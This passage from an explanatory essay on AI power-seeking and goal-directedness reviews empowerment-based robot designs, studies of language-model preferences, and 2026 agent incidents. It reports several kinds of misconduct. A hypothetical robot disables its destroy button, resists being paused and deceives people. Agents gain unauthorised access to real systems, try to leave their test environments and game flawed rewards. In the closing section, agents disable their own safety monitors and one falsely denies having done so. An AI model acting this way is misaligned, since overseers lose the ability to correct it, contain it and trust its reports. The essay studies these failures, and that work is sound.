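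Protecting her against a million others requires a ξ of about 20. But at that setting, one person with 1 bit contributes as much to the sum as a million people with 2 bits each. So the robot would pass up large gains for nearly everybody to secure a tiny gain for whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

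### Soft maximisation

The robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score. If Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects to follow from action a, it chooses a with a probability proportional to

2^(b × Q(a))

where b sets how strongly it maximises. With b = 5, an action that is one bit better than another is 32 times as likely, while one that is a tenth of a bit better is only 1.4 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which a strict maximiser might sacrifice to raise the score.

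Softness helps when the best actions have similar scores, but it protects much less against a large error in a score. The rule has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty when every action starts out equally likely, but it lacks a quantilizer's cap on how much more likely an action can become. If the robot overestimates one action by 10 bits, that action becomes 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely relative to the others.

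Softness also leaves some chance that the robot will take actions it knows are bad. In the supplement to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that has access to switches that destroy the world and will sometimes flip them by mistake. They suggest that the robot could plan as though it made more mistakes than it does.

### How long a menu, and how many confirmations?

An empowerment maximiser would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot allows for the fact that a long menu is confusing. Suppose that the factory's owner wants one of k items and picks it with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means that she chooses more accurately. Her power is then

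I = log₂ k + ζ log₂( e^β/(e^β + k − 1) )

The first term grows with the length of the menu and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length,

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 items:

| Items on the menu | 2 | 5 | 19 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she gets what she wants | 95% | 83% | 53% | 29% | 9% |
| Her power in bits | 0.86 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 0.75 |

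The robot stops well short of 200 items, but she still chooses the wrong item from its preferred menu almost half the time. Many people would rather have five items and choose the right one 83 per cent of the time. With ζ = 2, her chance of success at the robot's preferred length is close to a half for any β that makes her a reasonably accurate chooser. A larger ζ shortens the menu, and at ζ = 3 she succeeds about two times in three.

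The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose the owner can order it to do A or B, and makes a mistake with probability ε each time she answers. The robot acts once she has given the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if her answers differ. Her chance of getting what she wants, with a discount of γ per answer for delay, is

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With a 10 per cent error rate and γ = 0.99, C is 0.891 for k = 1, 0.964 for k = 2 and 0.958 for k = 3. The robot therefore chooses k = 2, which means that it asks back once. (The 2025 paper gave two confirmations, because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.)

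That calculation assumes a robot that cares only about her present power. If it also cares about her later power, it has a reason to ask more often, because she keeps the choice open until it acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that it will eventually obey, since an order it never carried out would give her no power. The delay is still a mild form of the problem with the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered and wouldn't land.

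### A key, a door and one person

In the 2025 simulations, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square she wanted and treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned a model of how she would walk to each square, then learned its own policy with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and b = 5. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

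The last step is the most interesting, because a robot rewarded only for opening the door would have had no reason to clear the doorway. But the simulation had only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would share power among several people. It also gave the robot no off switch, no way to mislead her and no way to gain power for itself. The evidence on those matters comes from small worked examples.

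### Pause buttons, false beliefs and spare switches

Suppose the owner can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button gives her one more goal, but each time she uses it she loses the robot's help for a while. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot leaves the pause button working if it expects her to use it less than about one time in eleven. A destroy button would end the robot's help permanently, so the robot disables that button unless it estimates her chance of pressing it at each step to be below roughly 1 in 1,000.

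The more the robot helps, the less it tolerates a pause. By the same formula, if its help raised her total from 90 goals to 1,000, the robot would leave the pause button working only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in 10,000. Heitzig and Potham list willingness to accept correction among the likely benefits of their design, and this result limits that benefit. A robot that overestimates its usefulness will resist a pause most strongly, just when people most need to pause it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that faulty training could produce a "convenient" model of the world and lead to wishful thinking.

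The robot may also mislead people. In an example from the 2025 supplement, two people each choose whether to give way or push ahead, and these are their chances of getting what they want:

| | The other gives way | The other pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| She gives way | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She pushes ahead | 1 | 1/6 |

If both have correct beliefs about each other, one pushes ahead and always succeeds, while the other gives way and succeeds a third of the time. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will push ahead, both give way, and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. That is fairer and better on average, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot expects them to do. They also say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they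 raise total human power. However, the example lasts only one round. Over more rounds, the two would find out their beliefs were false and might stop trusting the robot, which would make it less useful to them.

Their third example involves boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Suppose each box holds ten switches, and people can read the labels on only four. The robot opens a box, hands over those four and keeps the other six, because handing over switches that people can't use would waste time. It then moves on to the next box. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. If opening the next box required the robot to flip the switches it had kept, it would flip them.

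Heitzig and Potham find it debatable whether this is a problem, because the person's power has grown too. But the measure counts in full any power of hers that depends on the robot's continued cooperation. If the robot breaks down or turns out to have the wrong goal, she has to deal with a machine that controls more switches than she does. As a safeguard, they propose making the robot plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of failing or of starting to minimise human power.

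### Whose power counts?

The total P covers only the people whom the designers include, and anyone they leave out is in the same position as the bystander in the grid. But including everyone creates another problem, because each extra person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum inside P and so lowers P. With ξ = 1, one person with 3 bits gives P = 3, and two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. A robot that could affect who exists would therefore have a reason to discourage births and, if the dead dropped out of the sum, to favour deaths. This problem doesn't arise in Heitzig and Potham's examples, which use a fixed set of people. They expect difficulties over population ethics and over who counts as human, and leave them open.

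Individuals also may not be the right unit to empower. A reply to *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment* treats the choice of whom to empower as a major problem, and says the answer clearly shouldn't be individual human brains alone.

Suppose that about a million people vote between two candidates, each person equally likely to choose either. A person's own vote raises her candidate's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 50.04 per cent, which adds only about 0.002 bits to her power. If the robot replaced the election with a coin toss, everyone would lose those 0.002 bits, and with ξ = 1 the total P would also fall by only 0.002, even though the voters would have lost control of their government. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure the power of every group to attain shared goals. This would capture the loss, but the number of possible groups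 doubles with each extra person.

### Which goals count?

An assistant that maximises people's options without regard to their goals can give them options they have no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can give her one of two sets of controls. The first is seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one of them or none, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets her attain her goal, whichever of the four it is, at any of the three steps, but it allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment gives her the switches, and she can't attain her goal.

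They also consider an assistant that maximises how much the outcome reveals about her goal. This objective rules out the useless board, but not crossed wires. If asking for clips always produces nails and asking for nails always produces clips, an observer can still work out from the result what she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that swapping outcomes leaves the amount of information unchanged, even when it leaves her no chance of attaining any goal.

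These are extreme cases, so they also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were crossed. They ranked 50 states in each by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's individual power. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Measuring attainment therefore seems better than measuring influence alone, but somebody then has to supply the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham point out that the list can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others. For example, it might contain 1,000 goals about the colour of the owner's walls and one about being able to leave the building. Losing the exit would then lower her score by only log₂(1,001/1,000), or about 0.001 bits, so the robot would lock her in if doing so made two more wall colours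 available to her.

They suggest avoiding a separate list by counting every possible state of the world as a goal. That moves the problem, because someone must still decide how the robot's model divides the world into states. The power-seeking theorems have the same weakness, as Thorstad's Dreamland shows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises people's capabilities can also exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself.

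The list also includes goals that people would be better off not pursuing, and goals that would hurt others. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to hand over dangerous tools only if it thinks people are very unlikely to do harm with them, because the victims would lose power. This protects people from one another, but also leads the robot to restrict what they may do to themselves.

### Choices that close options

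In the most extreme example in the 2025 supplement, the robot decides whether to let a person with 100 goals have a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to her power because it gives her one more option, but taking it would leave her with only one goal, staying alive. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the robot lets her have the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step is less than about one in a million.

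Few people would object to that, but the same calculation applies to ordinary decisions. Suppose the owner wants to retire and sell the factory, which would permanently halve the number of goals she can attain. By the same formula, the robot would let her have this choice only if she were almost certain not to retire, with a chance of less than about 1 in 10,000 at each step.

The robot treats its own commitments more favourably. Heitzig and Potham proved that, in a simple case, a robot that can bind itself to a plan will do so, because people can attain more when they know how it will behave. A promise from one person to another can also count as a gain if it helps the other person enough. But the robot will count a commitment that matters only to the person who makes it, such as a vow never to drink again, as a loss unless it raises her own future power.

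Heitzig and Potham suggest two changes that could help. One is to weight the goals by how likely she is to have them, and to update the weights as the robot learns about her. If she clearly wanted to retire, retirement would count for much more than the goals it ruled out. This moves the design back towards an assistant that infers goals and might infer the wrong ones.

The other is to use total power as a limit instead of a goal. The robot would help whoever it serves unless it expected long-term human power to fall below its present level. It could then help the owner retire whenever gains elsewhere made up for the power she lost, but it would have to refuse her in a year when everybody's power was already falling.

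## Do today's AI systems behave like any of these agents?

Most of the agents discussed so far follow a formula that their designers chose. Nobody chooses one for the language models behind today's AI agents. Developers train a model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards for good answers and finished tasks. People have to infer any resulting goals from the model's behaviour, and quite different agents can behave the same way for a long time.

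### Why a reward need not become a goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained on a reward usually won't have that reward as its goal. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which use rewards to make some actions more likely in some situations. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the habits that led to the action, such as spotting rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens a habit of thinking about the button only if such thoughts helped to produce the action.

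Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not seek reward itself, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the most reward, but their conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

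Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner expected capable agents to care about reward somewhat, but not to make it their main goal.

Critics object that a simple training method can produce a network that does its own planning, and that it might plan to get reward. Language models also pose a difficulty, because Turner expected an agent to acquire other goals before it had any thoughts about reward, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen such thoughts from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely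 than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

Models learn to exploit flaws in their training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes, including a flawed proxy and a chance to tamper with the reward. Language models often learned to exploit these loopholes without anyone telling them to. But exploiting a flaw doesn't reveal the motive. A coding agent that copies the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem might be seeking reward or only trying to pass the tests.

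Tampering with the reward itself would be better evidence. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model in stages towards tampering, and it altered its own reward function in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking, but warns that several are easy to confuse with one another. A model might aim for a high reward on the whole task, reinforcement for each action, or its own deployment. These motives could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. A model that aimed to be deployed might give up some reward to look safe.

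### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A language-model agent that works all night to fill an order for nine paperclips may be maximising clips, settling for enough, keeping options open for their own sake, or simply persisting with the task. The table shows how these explanations differ.

| Situation | Maximising clips | Settling for enough | Keeping options for their own sake | Persisting with the task |
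|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order is complete and wire remains | Makes more clips | Stops | Keeps the wire and looks for more | Stops |
| No permitted method will finish the order | Tries other methods | Delivers fewer clips or reports failure | Keeps the wire | Tries other methods |
| The agent finds a key that the order doesn't require | Takes it if it leads to more clips | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
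| The owner cancels the order | Carries on | Stops | Keeps the wire | Stops |

"Settling for enough" here has Simon's meaning, so the agent lowers its threshold when no option meets it. An agent with a fixed threshold would behave like the persistent agent. Most tests of AI agents record whether the agent finished the task, which does little to distinguish the four types of agent.

### Do language models have utility functions?

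Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies at random around an average μ, with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

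P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model picks the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. The largest had preference cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested, compared with a quarter for a model answering at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, even when they had to work out the odds.

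Another test used 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. A start that leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time should then be worth 0.7, and one that leads there 20 per cent of the time should be worth 0.2. Larger models' preferences came closer to this pattern. It disappeared when the researchers made the odds unrealistic, which suggests that the models valued the starting points for the endings they were likely to lead to.

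These results are good evidence that large models give consistent answers. Critics point out that consistent answers are only a precondition for maximising utility. People often say they prefer one thing and choose another, and a model's answers may likewise have little to do with what it does when it can use tools and its actions have consequences.

Mazeika and colleagues asked some open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a named museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These questions still test only what a model says, and a satisficer could get a similar score. It would choose the best option 60 per cent of the time if it accepted only the best on a fifth of the questions and picked at random between the best two on the rest.

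Forcing the model to choose also hides any preferential gaps, although Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences. If the model could decline to choose, researchers could use Thornley's test for gaps by making one option slightly better and checking whether the model still declines.

For preferences about quantities, such as numbers of lives, the researchers found that the curve

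U(N) = a ln(N) + b

often fitted very well. On this curve, going from 10 to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The utility of a capped agent would stop rising at some point, but this never does. That seems right for lives, and it would be more worrying for paperclips.

Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. These answers are evidence about what the model values, but a model could give them whether it pursued those values hard or not at all.

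The researchers also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Larger models tended to strongly oppose coercive power, with some exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed than smaller ones to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

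A model that likes power might value it as a means or as an end. Training could accidentally teach a model to value power as an end, through the kind of mistaken reward that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes. One way to test for this would be to see whether the model gives up anything for an option it knows it will never use. An agent that values options only as means has no reason to do so.

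### Keeping quantities in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how models behave over many steps by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

In the simplest task, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models largely succeeded, and could wait when the quantity was too high. So these models can pursue a bounded target, at least when there is only one.

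When there were two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models often did well at first and then let one quantity rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second resource by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a step. The quantity was then almost 11,000 above its target. In that step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

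Another task rewarded the model for adding to two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. The model could add ten units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put all ten into the first total at every step, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its additions earned about 254 points over the run, compared with 337 for an even split, while the imbalance penalty for the last step alone was 460 points. A hint about balance improved performance but didn't prevent such failures.

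Pihlakas and Kuriakose say this resembles a runaway optimiser. The models weren't maximising the rewards they received, because those rewards favoured balance. They might have switched to maximising a single quantity, but the researchers also suggest that models may copy patterns in their own recent actions.

The details give some support to the copying explanation. Consumption of 15, 20, 25 and 30 units looks like a sequence that a text predictor would continue. In another run, GPT-4o mini overshot one target by more than 200, then reduced its consumption from 10 units to 3, one unit at a time. An agent trying to maximise that quantity would have had no reason to make this reduction.

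In the remaining task, the models harvested a resource that regrows. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 units and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although it could have taken 5 units at every step without the stock ever falling below 20. The repeating cycle suggests a habit more than a satisficer's threshold, though harvesting less than it could have could look like satisficing. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, so less grew back.

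Researchers could test the copying explanation by removing the history, which the tasks don't require, or by starting a run with one quantity already far above its target. A model that copies its past actions should recover when it has none to copy, but a maximiser should keep maximising. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and both models date from 2024, so their study provides little evidence of how common such behaviour is in current agents.

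Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define "goal drift" as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. This drift may be partly a failure of memory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A real change of goal would presumably be harder to fix this way.

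### Having influence and wanting it

Empowerment can also serve as a measure of what an agent is able to do. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment, the version based on the actions an agent actually takes. For each action, they compare the probability of a later state with and without knowledge of the action:

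log₂ [ P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state) ]

They then average over actions and states. If an agent picks one of two doors with equal probability, and each leads to a different room, the result is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit.

This is hard to calculate from text, because many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues trained neural networks to convert text into numbers and score how well a later observation fits what came before. In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact calculation is possible, the networks' estimates ranked states in much the same order as the exact values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

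Agents with more empowerment generally earned more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and performance fell too. Among four models browsing simulated websites, empowerment and reward were strongly correlated on three of the four kinds of site. They had no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices.

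The measure can also mislead. On tasks involving a simulated copy of Reddit, one model scored quite highly on empowerment but did poorly on the tasks, because it went to real websites in 40 per cent of its attempts. In a customer-service test, small models scored well on empowerment by inventing invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. Ordinary incompetence explains this behaviour, though it could look like a preference for keeping options open.

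Song and colleagues also studied an agent that had to find login details before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Estimating empowerment could help people notice when an agent gains access to something important.

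If an agent logs in to a system because its task requires it, that doesn't show that it values access for its own sake. A more informative experiment would leave the login details within reach of an agent that could finish its task without them. If the agent logged in anyway, and kept doing so across many unrelated tasks, that would be some evidence that it valued options in themselves.

### Reckless persistence in 2026

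In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving much more capable agents. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

Anthropic identified two problems. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which models dismissed or misread evidence that they were dealing with real systems. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

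The company then tested models in simulations of similar situations, including a security exercise they couldn't solve within the permitted limits and tasks they couldn't finish without going outside the test environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
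| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did better, but these results don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke it. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after expressing the belief that the situation was simulated, which it was.

Persistence explains these incidents better than a desire for options does, since the models used the access they gained to pursue the exercise. Maximising is harder to rule out, because a security exercise is usually all or nothing. An agent that maximises its chance of success, an agent with a fixed threshold and an agent that won't give up would all keep looking for a way to succeed. They would differ after succeeding, so a tester could distinguish them by leaving the agent running to see whether it stops, keeps checking its answer or starts collecting more access.

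Some of the models' behaviour doesn't fit relentless pursuit of success. One model tried to abandon its task when its target became unavailable, and later tried to abandon it seven more times. Another stopped when it realised that it had reached a real company. When Anthropic reran that model from the same point, it backed off only about 5 per cent of the time, so its restraint the first time may have been luck.

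Anthropic suspects that the differences between models come mainly from flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit such flaws, and in another test this version attacked a simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. This fits Turner's account of reward, in which training strengthens habits that can carry over to situations without rewards.

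OpenAI had similar trouble with its long-running model. In July it warned that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it paused internal access while adding safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the model behaved this way because it was trained to keep working without giving up and applied that training too broadly. The model's unwanted actions served the user's goal, so the problem was more how it pursued the goal than the goal itself.

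A case that OpenAI reported in October is more ambiguous. Two agents doing routine coding work weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied having removed its monitor. OpenAI said the agents' behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

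An agent might remove a monitor because it gets in the way of a task, or because the agent wants to act unobserved. OpenAI is developing tests for the second tendency. One approach would be to give an agent two equally easy ways to finish its work, only one of which leaves the monitor running. If the agent regularly chose to remove the monitor, persistence at the task wouldn't explain the choice. Persistence also doesn't explain the false denial, which did nothing to complete the coding task. The agent may have been mistaken about what it had done, or may have been trying to hide it.
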